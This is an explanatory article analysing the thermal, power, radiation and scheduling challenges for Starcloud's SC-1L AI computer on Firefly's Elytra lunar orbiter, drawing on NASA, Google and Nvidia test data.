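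For one kilowatt, that would shrink the radiator from 1.6 square meters to about 1.1. But even a perfect heat pump would need about 120 watts, and a real one would need more. Elytra has more room for mass than for electricity, so a bigger radiator looks like the better choice for SC-1L.

The panel needn't be heavy, either. Forethought estimates that radiators from the era of the International Space Station shed about 13 watts per kilogram, so this computer would need a 77 kg radiator. Lightweight carbon-fiber panels might shed 170 to 360 watts per kilogram, which would cut the weight to between three and six kilograms. Nobody has deployed such panels at the scale of an orbital data center, but SC-1L would need only a couple of square meters.

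### Heat from the Moon

The sunlit ground of the Moon is hotter than the radiator in this example. Gomez, Hamill and colleagues (2022), in *Lunar Thermal Analysis Guidebook (L-TAG)*, a NASA training course, give temperatures above 390 kelvin (117 °C) where the Sun is directly overhead, and below 90 kelvin at night. If the ground were a perfect emitter, at 390 kelvin it would give off

5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 390⁴ = about 1,300 watts per square meter.

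NASA used similar figures to design LRO, its mapping orbiter. *Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter (LRO) Rapid Thermal Design Development*, by Baker, Garrison and colleagues, lists 1,335 watts per square meter for the hottest case at noon, 1,114 for the coldest case at noon, and 5 over the night side. The noon figures assume that the ground emits as infrared all the sunlight it doesn't reflect, which is reasonable because the Moon has no air to carry the heat away and its soil conducts very little of it downward.

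Somewhat less of this heat reaches a spacecraft, because the Moon doesn't fill its view and the ground is cooler away from the noon point. *Thermal Environment for Lunar Orbiting Spacecraft Based on Non-Uniform Planetary Infrared Radiation* (2025), which uses surface temperatures measured by LRO, gives a peak of 1,023 watts per square meter on the side facing the Moon, for an orbit about 100 km up. A surface that emits infrared well also absorbs it well. A radiator with an emissivity of 0.9 would absorb about 920 watts per square meter while emitting 535, so it would heat the computer instead of cooling it. To emit more heat than it absorbed, the radiator would have to be hotter than about 366 kelvin, or 93 °C.

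Direct sunlight is stronger than the Moon's heat but easier to deal with. Most of its energy is at shorter wavelengths than a radiator emits, so a white or mirrored coating can reflect sunlight and still give off heat. Johnston told MCJ that a radiator facing the Sun can emit about 80% as much waste heat as one facing away. That would require a coating that absorbs only about 8% of sunlight, which is plausible for a new mirrored surface. This approach doesn't work for the Moon's heat because, as Gomez and colleagues explain, the ground and the radiator emit in overlapping bands of infrared. A coating that reflected the Moon's heat would also stop the radiator from giving off the computer's heat.

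The table applies these figures to the one-kilowatt computer, assuming a coating that absorbs 10% of sunlight. It leaves out the smaller amount of sunlight reflected off the Moon or Earth.

| What the radiator faces | Heat absorbed, W/m² | Net heat shed, W/m² | Area needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty space, in shade | 0 | 535 | 1.9 m² |
| The Moon's night side | About 4 | 531 | 1.9 m² |
| The Sun | 136 | 399 | 2.5 m² |
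| Earth, from 500 km up | About 190 | 345 | 2.9 m² |
| The lunar horizon, near noon | About 305 | 230 | 4.3 m² |
| Sunlit lunar ground, near noon | About 920 | None | No area is enough |

As the row for Earth shows, Starcloud's experience so far comes from a very different thermal environment. Earth gives off roughly 230 to 250 watts per square meter of infrared day and night, so a satellite there can point its radiator down and still lose heat. A radiator pointing down at the Moon would work very well on the night side and overheat near noon, repeating the cycle about every two hours. NASA (2005) described the thermal environment at the Moon as more severe than that of low Earth orbit or Mars, and closer to Mercury's.

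Still, an orbiter has an advantage over a lander. Soil fills half the view from a vertical panel on the surface. According to *Optimized Radiator Geometries for Hot Lunar Thermal Environments* (2013), the fluid in such a panel has to be hotter than about 325 kelvin to shed any heat at noon, so the 320-kelvin radiator in this example could not shed heat there at that time.

### Who decides where the radiator points?

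The best place for SC-1L's radiator is on a side of Elytra that always faces away from the Moon and, if possible, from the Sun. The LRO team gave its main radiator a clear view of space and recommended doing so "even if this means re-doing the mechanical design". Starcloud can't redesign Elytra around its computer. It may be able to choose among a few mounting positions, but Firefly will control which way the spacecraft points.

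The best place for a radiator will depend partly on the other payloads. While Ocula's telescopes photograph the ground, the opposite side of Elytra faces away from the Moon and would suit a radiator well. If Elytra instead kept the antenna of COLLINS, the navigation experiment, pointed at Earth throughout its orbit, a radiator opposite the antenna would face the ground whenever Elytra was between the Moon and Earth. At full moon, that ground would be in sunlight.

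LRO's controllers faced a conflict of this kind. *Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter (LRO) Thermal On-Orbit Performance* (Baker, Cottingham and Peabody) describes a maneuver that tilted the spacecraft to point one instrument at the edge of the Moon. A prelaunch analysis had shown that the sensors of LRO's main camera would reach their 30 °C limit after half an hour in a similar position. The controllers switched the camera off for the whole maneuver, and the other instrument took its pictures. Firefly could also switch off SC-1L during such a maneuver, which would lose some computing time but not damage the payload.

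### Electricity in the Moon's shadow

The length of an orbit depends on the distance from the Moon's center and the strength of the Moon's gravity. The Moon's radius is 1,737 km, so an orbit 100 km up has a radius of 1,837 km. The gravitational constant times the Moon's mass is about 4,903 km³/s², which gives

orbital period = 2π × √(1,837³ ÷ 4,903) = about 7,070 seconds, or 118 minutes.

The longest shadow occurs when the orbit passes directly behind the Moon as seen from the Sun. The shadow is almost as wide as the Moon itself, and the fraction of the orbit inside it is

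arcsin(1,737 ÷ 1,837) ÷ 180° = 71° ÷ 180° = 39%.

The payload would spend 46 minutes of each orbit in darkness and 72 in sunlight. This is consistent with data from NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter, which flew lower for much of its mission and spends at most 50 minutes of each orbit in darkness, according to Baker and colleagues.

To keep a one-kilowatt computer running through the shadow, the battery has to supply

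1 kilowatt × 46 ÷ 60 hours = about 0.8 kilowatt-hours

before losses, or roughly what ten laptop batteries hold. The battery should be considerably larger than that, because Elytra would pass through the shadow about 4,500 times a year, and batteries last longer if each cycle drains only part of their charge. If Firefly wanted to use no more than 30% each time, SC-1L alone would need a battery of about 2.6 kilowatt-hours.

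The solar panels would then have to run the computer and recharge the battery during the 72 minutes of sunlight. That takes about 1,600 watts, or two-thirds of the 2,400 watts Firefly advertises for Elytra Dark, before counting losses or anything else on board. Continuous operation might be possible in theory, but it would leave little power for the rest of the spacecraft.

Starcloud promotes its orbital data centers as having "abundant solar energy without batteries". That is realistic for its chosen orbits around Earth, which follow the line between day and night. A spacecraft orbiting the Moon can also stay in continuous sunlight, but only for part of the year. This depends on the beta angle, the angle between the plane of the orbit and the direction of the Sun. At an altitude of 100 km, the spacecraft is in sunlight for its whole orbit when the beta angle is above about 71 degrees. This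 almost eliminates the cooling problem as well as the power problem, because the ground below is then near sunrise or sunset and so cool that the spacecraft receives only about 20 watts per square meter from it.

The angle between the Sun and the plane of LRO's polar orbit rose from 0 degrees on 30 September 2010 to 90 degrees on 27 December, while the temperature of one chip in the camera's electronics fell from 21 °C to 1 °C. With the angle changing at that rate, about one degree a day, an orbiter over the poles would have two periods of continuous sunlight a year, each lasting more than five weeks.

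SC-1L might not get any such periods. The beta angle can't be much larger than the orbit's tilt relative to the Moon's equator, and Firefly hasn't published Elytra's tilt. The Gruithuisen Domes are about 36 degrees north, so an orbit tilted by 36 to 90 degrees would pass over them. With a tilt below about 70 degrees, Elytra would pass through the Moon's shadow on every orbit, all year.

A higher orbit would help in either case. At 1,000 km, less than half as much infrared would reach the spacecraft. The longest shadow would still last about 47 minutes, but almost three hours of sunlight would follow, so the panels would need to supply only about 1.3 kilowatts for continuous computing.

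### How Starcloud-1 cooled its GPU

Starcloud's engineers removed about 80% of the H100's mass before launch, including its heat sinks and casing. Johnston told Sequoia Capital that they then submerged the GPU, motherboard and power systems in a phase-change material, which absorbs a lot of heat as it melts while its temperature barely rises. When the computer is off, the material slowly releases the heat and hardens again.

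"We can't run that continuously," Johnston said, adding that the aim was only to prove it worked. The power supply had a similar limit. Johnston told MCJ that the satellite runs on batteries much of the time, so the H100 has very likely worked only in bursts. Starcloud has shown that it can keep a data-center GPU cool in space for short periods, but not yet for days or weeks.

Starcloud hasn't published the GPU's temperature in orbit, the name of the material or the length of a typical run, but the amount of material needed can be roughly estimated. A computer using one kilowatt for 20 minutes releases 1.2 million joules of heat. Paraffin wax, a common phase-change material, absorbs about 200,000 joules per kilogram as it melts, so 6 kg would absorb all of that heat. That much wax would fit easily on a 60 kg satellite.

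Detailed measurements of this method in orbit are hard to find. *Advancing CubeSat thermal management* (2026), which describes its own measurements as rare, covers a 3D-printed heat sink filled with phase-change material that flew on a small Australian satellite in August 2024. Starcloud could help by publishing temperatures from Starcloud-1.

For Starcloud-2, the company has switched to a cooling system that could run continuously. Liquid flowing past the chips carries their heat to the satellite's folding radiator. Johnston says the system has worked in vacuum chambers, but it hasn't flown yet. New Space Economy writes that cooling Starcloud's satellites requires no mechanical energy, which can't be right for this design because something has to pump the liquid.

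SC-1L could use either method. The phase-change material seems the better fit for a box on the side of someone else's spacecraft, since it has no pump to fail and no large panel to block antennas and telescopes. It would still need a modest radiator to release the stored heat.

Johnston says Starcloud spends about 70% of its engineering time on the heat problem. One of its engineers worked on the cooling of NASA's Europa Clipper, a probe to Jupiter, and designed the thermal system of Firefly's lunar lander. That engineer therefore already knows the lunar environment and how Firefly builds spacecraft.

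### Running the computer part of the time

The table compares three schedules for the one-kilowatt computer, assuming that the radiator faces away from the ground and the Sun and that there is enough phase-change material on board to spread the heat evenly over the orbit.

| Schedule per orbit | Battery energy for computing | Average solar power needed in sunlight | Radiator area |
|---|---|---|---|
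| All 118 minutes | 0.8 kWh | 1.6 kW | 1.9 m² |
| The 72 minutes of sunlight | None | 1 kW | 1.1 m² |
| 20 minutes in shadow | 0.3 kWh | 0.3 kW | 0.3 m² |

Elytra has the most electricity over the day side, where the ground also gives off the most heat. Over the night side, cooling is easy, but all the power has to come from the battery. Elytra could charge its battery in sunlight and run SC-1L on stored images in the dark, when even a badly placed radiator would work.

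Twenty minutes per orbit adds up to about four hours a day. If SC-1L carries an H100, it could still do more than twice as much work in that time as the larger Jetson could do running around the clock, going by Nvidia's advertised speeds. But the hardware would warm up and cool down about 12 times a day, which stresses soldered joints. The phase-change material would reduce these temperature swings, and heaters could keep the electronics from getting too cold between runs.

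Eclipses are the only time SC-1L will almost certainly have to stay off. When Earth passes between the Sun and the Moon, an orbiter can lose sunlight for much longer than usual. On 21 December 2010, LRO was in Earth's shadow for 151 minutes. A one-kilowatt computer would have used 2.5 kilowatt-hours in that time, three times as much as during an ordinary pass through the Moon's shadow. Before the eclipse, LRO's controllers used spare electricity to warm the main electronics, so they didn't have to run heaters that might have drawn 100 watts. They also shut down everything they could do without.

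The first total lunar eclipse after SC-1L's earliest possible launch is on 31 December 2028, and two more follow in 2029. Firefly could prepare for them as NASA did. SC-1L might help with this by warming the spacecraft while it runs Starcloud's computing jobs, since a computer turns electricity into heat as effectively as a heater does.

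## Can its chips withstand radiation beyond Earth's magnetic field?

Modern AI chips can probably survive in lunar orbit for years, but radiation will sometimes cause errors. In a quiet year, a chip there absorbs less radiation than it would in some orbits around Earth, and far less than similar chips have tolerated in tests. The bigger worry is that a single particle can corrupt a calculation or crash a computer. SC-1L will be exposed to heavy ions and solar storms that Earth's magnetic field mostly keeps away from Starcloud-1.

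Starcloud has tested its chips in particle beams but has not released the results, so the best public evidence comes from tests of other AI chips, mainly Google's TPU and Nvidia's Jetson.

### How much radiation is there?

Earth's magnetic field traps protons and electrons in two belts that lie mostly above low Earth orbit. The inner belt dips lowest over the South Atlantic, where a satellite at Starcloud-1's altitude crosses its edge on some orbits.

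Galactic cosmic rays come from outside the solar system. Most are protons, and about 1% are nuclei heavier than helium, such as iron. Solar storms add bursts of particles, mainly protons, that can last for days. Earth's magnetic field deflects many particles from both sources before they reach a low orbit, especially near the equator, but the Moon has no such field of its own.

Engineers measure absorbed radiation in rads. One rad is a hundredth of a joule per kilogram of material, and 100 rads make one gray (Gy), the unit used in most lunar measurements. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) estimates a dose of about 150 rads a year for Google's Project Suncatcher, in a near-polar orbit and behind shielding equivalent to 10 mm of aluminum.

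CRaTER, an instrument on NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter, recorded a radiation dose of 0.22 to 0.27 milligrays a day 50 km above the Moon, according to *The Lunar Lander Neutron and Dosimetry (LND) Experiment on Chang'E 4* (2020). *Radiation Environment In Earth-Moon Space* (2010) gives similar results from India's Chandrayaan-1 orbiter, and a dose for the journey to the Moon.

| Place | Measurement or estimate | In rads |
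|---|---|---|
| Earth orbit, about 650 km up | Google's estimate | 150 a year |
| Lunar orbit, 50 km up | 0.22–0.27 milligrays a day | 8–10 a year |
| Lunar orbit, 100 km up | 10 micrograys an hour | 9 a year |
| Lunar orbit, 200 km up | 11 micrograys an hour | 10 a year |
| Journey from Earth to the Moon | 1.3 grays in total | 130, once |

Lunar orbit looks mild by this measure because it has no radiation belts. The Moon also blocks cosmic rays from below. It covers about a third of the sky at 100 km and about 28% at 200 km, which would account for most of the small rise in dose between the two altitudes. However, cosmic rays striking the lunar surface knock out new particles, some of which reach the spacecraft (*Radial Evolution of the April 2020 Stealth Coronal Mass Ejection*, 2021).

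SC-1L could receive more radiation on the way to the Moon than in all its years in orbit there. Chandrayaan-1's dose on the journey was about what it would have received in 15 quiet years at the Moon, and nearly all of it came from Earth's radiation belts. At the peak, protons in the belts delivered as much radiation in 40 minutes as the spacecraft would receive in a year in lunar orbit. If Elytra loops around Earth before leaving, as Firefly plans for the mission before this one, it may cross the belts repeatedly. SC-1L's dose depends on the route and on its casing, since a few millimeters of metal stop many belt particles. Starcloud would do well to keep the computer off during those crossings.

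When the Sun is quiet, its magnetic field is weaker and more cosmic rays reach the Moon. *Variations of the Galactic Cosmic Rays in the Recent Solar Cycles* (2021) uses nearly 12 years of CRaTER data and suggests that the last solar minimum brought the highest dose rates at the Moon since the 1980s. The next minimum should come around 2030 or 2031, within Elytra's planned five years in orbit. But CRaTER's measurements range only from 0.22 to 0.27 milligrays a day, so this variation hardly affects the choice of chip.

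Solar storms are much less predictable than cosmic rays. A severe storm can deliver more than a year's worth of cosmic-ray dose in a day or two, depending on the shielding. Chandrayaan-1 flew when the Sun was quiet, so its figures don't include a major storm.

### From a particle to a wrong answer

Total ionizing dose damages chips slowly. Radiation traps electric charge in a chip's thin insulating layers. As the charge builds up, transistors leak current or switch at the wrong voltage, and eventually the chip stops working.

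A single-event effect happens suddenly, when one particle passes through the silicon and leaves a trail of loose charge. If enough of that charge collects in a memory cell, the stored bit flips from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. ESA's *SWARM vs. space radiation the first 10 years* lists more serious possibilities: several flipped bits at once, an interruption, a permanently stuck bit, or a latch-up, which is a runaway short circuit.

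The effect of a flipped bit depends on where it is. Many AI models store each value in a 16-bit format called bfloat16. Flipping the last bit of the value 0.5 changes it to 0.504, which will rarely matter. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which can ruin everything calculated from it. *A Case for Application-Aware Space Radiation Tolerance in Orbital Computing* (2024) found that errors in a neural network's parameters don't always affect its results, and argued that correcting every error can be wasteful.

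If the damaged bit belongs to a program's instructions or to a memory address, the program may jump to the wrong place and freeze. Engineers call this a functional interrupt, and a restart usually fixes it. A latch-up is more dangerous. The particle switches on an unintended path between the power supply and ground, and the chip can burn out unless something cuts the power quickly.

Radiation can also cause errors that are harder to notice than a crash. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (Memon, Graczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an unprotected AI accelerator classified images from a set of ten pictures while in a proton beam. During one event, it gave 39 wrong answers in a row at its normal speed, each a class that matched none of the ten pictures. If SC-1L failed this way while searching for spacecraft, its reports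 would look normal even though they were wrong.

### What happened to AI chips in particle beams?

Google's team tested its Trillium TPU, an AI chip, and the chip's host server with a 67 MeV proton beam at the University of California, Davis. The beam was wide enough to cover the processor and the stacks of memory beside it. Even at its lowest intensity, it gave the chip the dose expected in a year in orbit in 75 minutes. During the exposure, the chip ran memory tests, heavy arithmetic and a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models.

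Accumulated dose affected the memory first. It began to behave irregularly after 2,000 rads, almost three times the 750 rads that Google expects over five years. Everything else on the chip still worked at 15,000 rads, the highest dose tested. SC-1L would receive about 175 rads over a Chandrayaan-like journey and five quiet years in lunar orbit, so even memory as sensitive as Trillium's would have a large margin left for storms.

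Single-event effects appeared much sooner. The transformer test produced a silent error about once every 17 rads. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that in orbit this would mean one wrong answer in three million, or about one every six weeks if the chip gives one answer per second. They consider this rate probably acceptable for inference, but an undetected error in training can carry over into later steps, and they want more research before training models in space.

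The TPU crashed once per 5,000 rads, but in the ordinary computer hosting it, the processor caused a crash or reboot every 450 rads and the memory caused one every 400. At 150 rads a year, the TPU would crash about once in 33 years and its host about once in 17 months. An H100 also needs a host, so Starcloud can't judge SC-1L's reliability from the GPU alone.

Nvidia's smaller chips have been tested with heavy ions as well as protons. *Mixed Software/Hardware-based Fault-Tolerance Techniques* (Rodriguez-Ferrandez, Kosmidis and colleagues, 2025) covers three proton campaigns, a heavy-ion campaign and a total-dose test of 12 devices, using the Jetson Orin and its predecessor, Xavier. An earlier paper, *Single Event Effects and Total Ionizing Dose Radiation Testing of NVIDIA Jetson* (Slater, Rutherford and colleagues, 2023), reported a lower dose limit for a complete Orin module. Slater and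 colleagues expected the module's voltage regulators and other small parts to be more sensitive than the main chip.

| Hardware | Dose limit while powered | Latch-up under heavy ions |
|---|---|---|
| Google Trillium | 2,000 rads for memory, over 15,000 for the rest | Google tested only with protons |
| Jetson Orin | 37,000–39,000 rads | None below an LET of 30 |
| Jetson Orin AGX module | 19,000 rads | Slater and colleagues tested only with protons |
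| Jetson Xavier | 22,000–24,000 rads | None below 15, and none destructive below 35.5 |

LET, or linear energy transfer, measures how much energy a particle deposits along its path, here in MeV·cm²/mg. Few cosmic rays have an LET above 30, so the Orin result is encouraging. If SC-1L carries a Jetson, radiation is unlikely to destroy its main chip.

These tests don't provide a fair ranking because their beams, programs and definitions of failure differed. NASA engineers, who have been testing small AI accelerators, say the field still needs methods for properly comparing different kinds of processors.

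### What has Starcloud-1 shown?

Johnston told Sequoia Capital that the H100 on Starcloud-1 had never needed a restart because of a problem in the chip itself. He said "power delivery and solid-state drives" might need more attention. He gave no count of memory errors, wrong answers or restarts elsewhere in the computer.

The restart record is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the chip is reliable. Trillium's crash rate suggests that a chip of this kind could run for decades in Earth orbit without crashing, so a few months without a restart is expected. But a much less reliable chip could have had the same record. If the H100 had run for a total of 30 days by then, for example, it would have had about a 5% chance of no crashes even if it crashed once every ten days on average. Starcloud hasn't published the total running time, which is shorter than the time in orbit because the satellite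 can't run the GPU continuously.

Johnston also argues that a flipped bit usually makes no difference to AI work because the output is already random. A chatbot asked twice for a poem, for example, will write two different poems of the same quality. This is reasonable for poems, but a flipped bit can produce complete nonsense, unlike a chatbot's normal randomness, which only selects among plausible words. The argument is weaker when SC-1L estimates a spacecraft's position from pictures, because there is only one right answer.

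Starcloud's ground tests are probably more informative than its satellite. By spring 2026, according to isstracker.pl, the company had completed three rounds of proton tests in Knoxville and one round of heavy-ion tests at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Johnston says a beam can simulate five years of radiation in 24 hours. When Sequoia asked whether anything had surprised him, he said a few things had, but called the findings "our core IP".

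### Why Earth orbit is only a partial rehearsal

Much of what Starcloud learns near Earth will apply at the Moon. Total radiation dose adds up in much the same way, and crash-recovery software doesn't depend on what caused the crash. But the mix of particles is different, and chips respond very differently to protons and heavy ions.

A proton usually upsets a modern chip only if it hits an atomic nucleus in or near the silicon, while a heavy ion can deposit enough charge simply by passing through. In tests by Rodriguez-Ferrandez and colleagues, an ion with an LET of 15 was about 1.4 million times as likely to halt an Orin as a 200 MeV proton was. If one particle in 1.4 million were such an ion, these ions would cause as many halts as all the protons but would barely change the measured dose.

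Starcloud-1 never goes beyond 45.4 degrees of latitude, where Earth's field still deflects most of the slower heavy ions, which deposit the most energy. The satellite could therefore work for years without properly testing the H100 against them. For SC-1L, one round of heavy-ion tests at Brookhaven may be more useful than a year of data from Starcloud-1. The most important result would be whether the H100 or its power circuits latch up, since latch-up is the most likely way for a single particle to end the experiment.

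The timing of errors also differs. Satellites in low Earth orbit suffer many of their errors over the South Atlantic, so an operator can pause important work for a few minutes during each crossing. At the Moon, cosmic rays arrive at a nearly constant rate throughout the day, so SC-1L has a clear reason to stop only during storms, which can last longer than many of its planned runs combined.

### Errors in 80 gigabytes of memory

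An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, or

80 × 10⁹ × 8 = 6.4 × 10¹¹ bits.

Google's test provides an error rate for the same general type of memory. Over 203 events, Trillium had one error that its built-in correction couldn't fix per 44 rads. Trillium has 32 gigabytes, or 2.56 × 10¹¹ bits, so the rate is

1 ÷ (44 × 2.56 × 10¹¹) = 8.9 × 10⁻¹⁴ errors per bit per rad.

At 150 rads a year, or 0.41 a day, an H100 in Google's orbit would have

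6.4 × 10¹¹ × 8.9 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 0.41 = 0.023 uncorrectable errors a day,

or one about every six weeks. At the Moon's 9 rads a year, the same calculation gives 0.0014 a day, or one every two years.

The second figure understates the error rate because it is calculated as if cosmic rays caused only as many errors per rad as Google's proton beam. Heavy ions could make the true rate several times higher, or more. But even if it were 100 times higher, a computer running continuously would have one uncorrectable memory error a week. Running 20 minutes per orbit, as described earlier, it would have one about every six weeks. That would be a nuisance for a commercial data center, but SC-1L could tolerate it.

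These errors remain after correction. The most common correction method, used in many servers, adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data. Each check bit records whether a particular set of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. When one bit flips, the pattern of failed checks identifies it, and the memory flips it back. If two bits flip in the same group of 64, the memory can detect the error but can't correct it.

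The number of flips before correction is unknown, because Trillium's memory reports corrected errors only above a threshold that Google couldn't change. If correction fixes 99% of them, the H100 would have 2.3 flips a day in Google's orbit and 0.14 at the Moon. The share corrected could be lower. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Jetson in Lunar Orbit Signals Commercial GPUs Are Ready for Spaceflight*, an analyst's article written partly with AI, reports that a Jetson Orin corrected roughly 80% of the events in a heavy-ion test.

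Two separate particles almost never cause an uncorrectable error together. The H100's memory contains ten billion groups of 64 bits, so even if 70 bits flipped in a month, the chance that two were in the same group would be less than one in a million. Most of the uncorrectable errors must therefore come from single particles that flip several neighboring bits or hit the memory's control circuits, so checking the memory more often wouldn't prevent many of them.

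Memory correction also doesn't protect numbers while the processor is working on them. Google found that most silent errors, which raise no alarm, began in the processor's logic and small on-chip memories. Silent errors occurred once per 17 rads, more than twice as often as Trillium's uncorrectable memory errors.

### The defenses and their costs

**Shielding** of 10 mm of aluminum stops protons up to about 50 MeV, which removes many of the particles from the radiation belts and solar storms. Around a box of 40 by 40 by 20 cm, it would weigh about 17 kg, which is within Elytra's spare capacity. Doubling the thickness would do little against cosmic rays, since a typical one has enough energy to cross more than a meter of aluminum. Some also hit nuclei in the shield and create new particles.

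The common method of **error correction** in memory adds one bit for every eight and uses a little power. Server GPUs such as the H100 already have error correction. Adding it in software to hardware that lacks it can create much more overhead. According to *A Case for Application-Aware Space Radiation Tolerance in Orbital Computing*, the extra data can exceed the original.

Files on the solid-state drive also need protection, especially since Johnston singled out drives as a possible weakness. Elytra's slow radio makes it impractical to resend a large AI model. Starcloud could instead store two copies of the model, with a checksum (a short number calculated from the data) for each small block. If a block failed its check, the computer would replace it with the good version from the other copy.

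**Checkpoints** are saved copies of unfinished work. If SC-1L processes pictures one at a time, it only needs to record each result, and a crash would lose only the picture in progress. A long training run has more to save, and writing all 80 gigabytes of memory to a drive at 3 gigabytes per second would take 27 seconds, or about 2% of a 20-minute session. A checkpoint can also preserve a silent error, so it makes sense to keep several older ones.

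Running a calculation twice and comparing the answers catches most one-off errors but uses twice the energy. A third run allows a majority vote but brings the total to three times the energy. SC-1L could save electricity by repeating a calculation only when the result is important, such as the detection of an unknown object, but it would then not catch errors that made it miss an object.

Repeating a calculation can also miss an error if the fault persists. The accelerator tested by Memon and colleagues might have given the same wrong answer twice. A picture with a known answer is a better check for persistent faults. If SC-1L processed one after every 20 real pictures, it would use about 5% more energy and have a good chance of detecting a fault like the accelerator's halfway through the 39 wrong answers it produced.

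**Automatic restart** requires a small extra circuit, and each restart loses some time. The circuit, called a watchdog, cuts the power if the computer stops sending it a regular signal. A GPU can freeze while the rest of the computer keeps running, so Rodriguez-Ferrandez and colleagues wrote software that detects a stalled GPU by tracking the commands sent to it, without changes to existing programs' code. A separate current limiter has to handle latch-ups, because a chip can burn out before a watchdog responds. All of this must work without human help, since Elytra will often be out of contact behind the Moon.

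SC-1L can also avoid some errors by staying off, for example during a solar storm. An unpowered chip can't latch up or make a calculation error, and it tolerates a higher total dose. The unpowered Orins reached 50,000 rads, the highest dose tested, while the powered ones failed before 40,000. Staying off loses only computing time, and Elytra's limited electricity may keep SC-1L off for most of each orbit anyway.

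Starcloud might eventually buy hardware designed for space. On 1 December 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced Kyber Galaxy, a "space-qualified" system that it is developing with SpaceX for orbital data centers. *Nvidia and SpaceX Will Put Vera Rubin AI Supercomputers in Orbit* (Faisal, 2026) describes the system as radiation-tolerant and able to recover from single-event upsets. However, it weighs about half a ton and holds 72 GPUs, so it is far too big for SC-1L. Nvidia's smaller Space-1 Vera Rubin Module is a more realistic candidate. Starcloud is working on it with Nvidia's engineers, and Johnston says the design takes radiation into account. The module may be tougher than the H100, but Starcloud has experience with the H100 and hasn't yet flown the module.

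## What could delay or end the mission?

SC-1L could launch in 2028, but 2029 looks slightly more likely. The first four landers in NASA's CLPS program all launched at least a year later than planned, and Firefly's next Moon mission has slipped from 2026 to 2027. After launch, SC-1L depends on the rocket and Elytra working, and no Elytra is known to have flown yet. If Blue Ghost crashed while landing, Starcloud's computer would still be in orbit and could probably carry out its whole experiment.

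### What "no earlier than 2028" means

The phrase rules out a launch before 1 January 2028 but sets no latest date. When Firefly Aerospace (2026) announced another Moon mission in June, it listed "delayed or failed launches" among the risks to its plans. Starcloud's contract may include a deadline or a refund, but the terms aren't public.

According to Boyle's summary line, the demonstration itself is planned for 2028. The experiment should start about two months after launch, so Firefly would have to launch by about the beginning of November 2028 to meet that date.

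If the launch is delayed by more than a few days, the mission may have to wait about a month. Blue Ghost needs the whole lunar day for its surface work, so it has to land soon after local sunrise, which happens once every 29.5 days at any given place on the Moon.

Firefly's earlier contracts give a rough idea of how long Mission 3 will take. NASA hired the company for its first Moon mission in February 2021, and it launched 47 months later. NASA awarded the second contract in March 2023, so even a launch on 1 January 2027 would come more than 45 months after the award. Mission 3 was awarded in December 2024. At the pace of the first mission, it would launch in November 2028, and a two-month delay would push it into 2029. Firefly now has a working lander design, which should save time.

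### Which failures would stop SC-1L?

| Step | If it fails | Could SC-1L still do its job? |
|---|---|---|
| Starcloud delivers the payload on time | Firefly could fly without it | No |
| The rocket launches the spacecraft | The whole mission ends | No |
| Elytra reaches lunar orbit | The spacecraft misses the Moon or never gets there | No, though it might run for a while in deep space |
| Elytra releases Blue Ghost | Elytra has to carry the lander around | Perhaps, with less propellant to spare and some cameras blocked |
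| Blue Ghost lands | NASA loses most of what it paid for | Yes |
| Solux supplies images | SC-1L loses its planned source of data | Partly, with other images |
| Elytra supplies power and a radio link | SC-1L can't run or can't report | No |
| SC-1L starts up and keeps working | Engineers can only restart it or change its software | No, unless that fixes it |

If SC-1L is late, it could miss its flight. NASA is the main customer, so Firefly may not delay the launch for Starcloud and could fly a dummy weight in the computer's place. This is a realistic risk, because Starcloud's first satellite flew six months late and its second has slipped into 2027.

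A failure of Solux would be less serious, because Starcloud could load test images before launch or send some by radio. At Elytra's 125 kilobits per second, sending one uncompressed 15.5-megabyte frame would take about 17 minutes. Processing these images would still test the computer in lunar orbit, but not its usefulness to Firefly.

### Would a failed landing end the experiment?

A lander failure after separation from Elytra would almost certainly not delay or end the SC-1L mission. Elytra would stay in orbit, and Firefly Aerospace's plan for SC-1L doesn't require any equipment on the lunar surface. If the lander crashed, SC-1L might even start up to two weeks early, because Elytra's relay work would be over.

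Lonestar's storage unit had no such protection, because it drew its power from a lander that fell over.

Firefly might still keep SC-1L switched off for a while if the lander crashed. Engineers would probably want to use Elytra to listen for the lander or photograph the crash site. They would also want to know whether the same fault could affect Elytra, because the two spacecraft share many components.

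A failure before separation would be much more dangerous. For example, if Blue Ghost leaked propellant on the way to the Moon, the escaping gas could turn the joined spacecraft, and Elytra would have to use its own propellant to correct the motion.

### Firefly's record

Firefly's Blue Ghost Mission 1 launched on a SpaceX Falcon 9 on 15 January 2025 and landed upright at Mare Crisium, a plain on the Moon's near side, on 2 March. It carried ten NASA payloads and worked through the lunar day and about five hours into the night. Firefly usually calls this the first successful commercial Moon landing. Dinner (2026), in *Private Blue Ghost moon lander passes critical review ahead of 2029 launch*, calls it the first "completely successful" one, which is more accurate because Intuitive Machines' Odysseus had landed a year earlier and sent back data despite tipping over.

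Elytra has no comparable record. Firefly Aerospace lists Elytra's defense mission in low Earth orbit as upcoming. The company bases its confidence in Elytra on parts from Blue Ghost Mission 1, including the main electronics, carbon-composite structure and Spectre engines, according to *NASA MoonFall*, its page about another lunar mission.

The parts Elytra shares with Blue Ghost lower the risk, especially for the engine burns that take Elytra to the Moon. But Blue Ghost's mission lasted 60 days, and SC-1L won't start until Elytra has been in space for about that long. That mission therefore provides little evidence about how Elytra's electronics will hold up during Starcloud's experiment, let alone over the planned five years.

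Blue Ghost Mission 2, which has not launched, should provide much better evidence because it will take the first Elytra to lunar orbit. NASA's original contract, worth just under $112 million, set the launch for 2026. NASA's *JPL’s User Terminal Payload Delivered to Firefly* still gave that year after the agency's engineers had delivered a radio payload to Firefly's factory in August 2025. In March 2026, in the article ASDNews reposted, Firefly expected its imaging service on the same Elytra to start no earlier than late 2026. The mission is now due no earlier than 2027, and on 17 November Schnautz still described it as upcoming.

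The delay matters to Starcloud because Firefly will want to apply what it learns from the first lunar Elytra to the second. If Mission 2 launched in early 2027, engineers would have months of data before finishing Mission 3. If it launched at the end of 2027, the first Elytra would reach the Moon in February 2028, when changes to the second would be expensive and slow.

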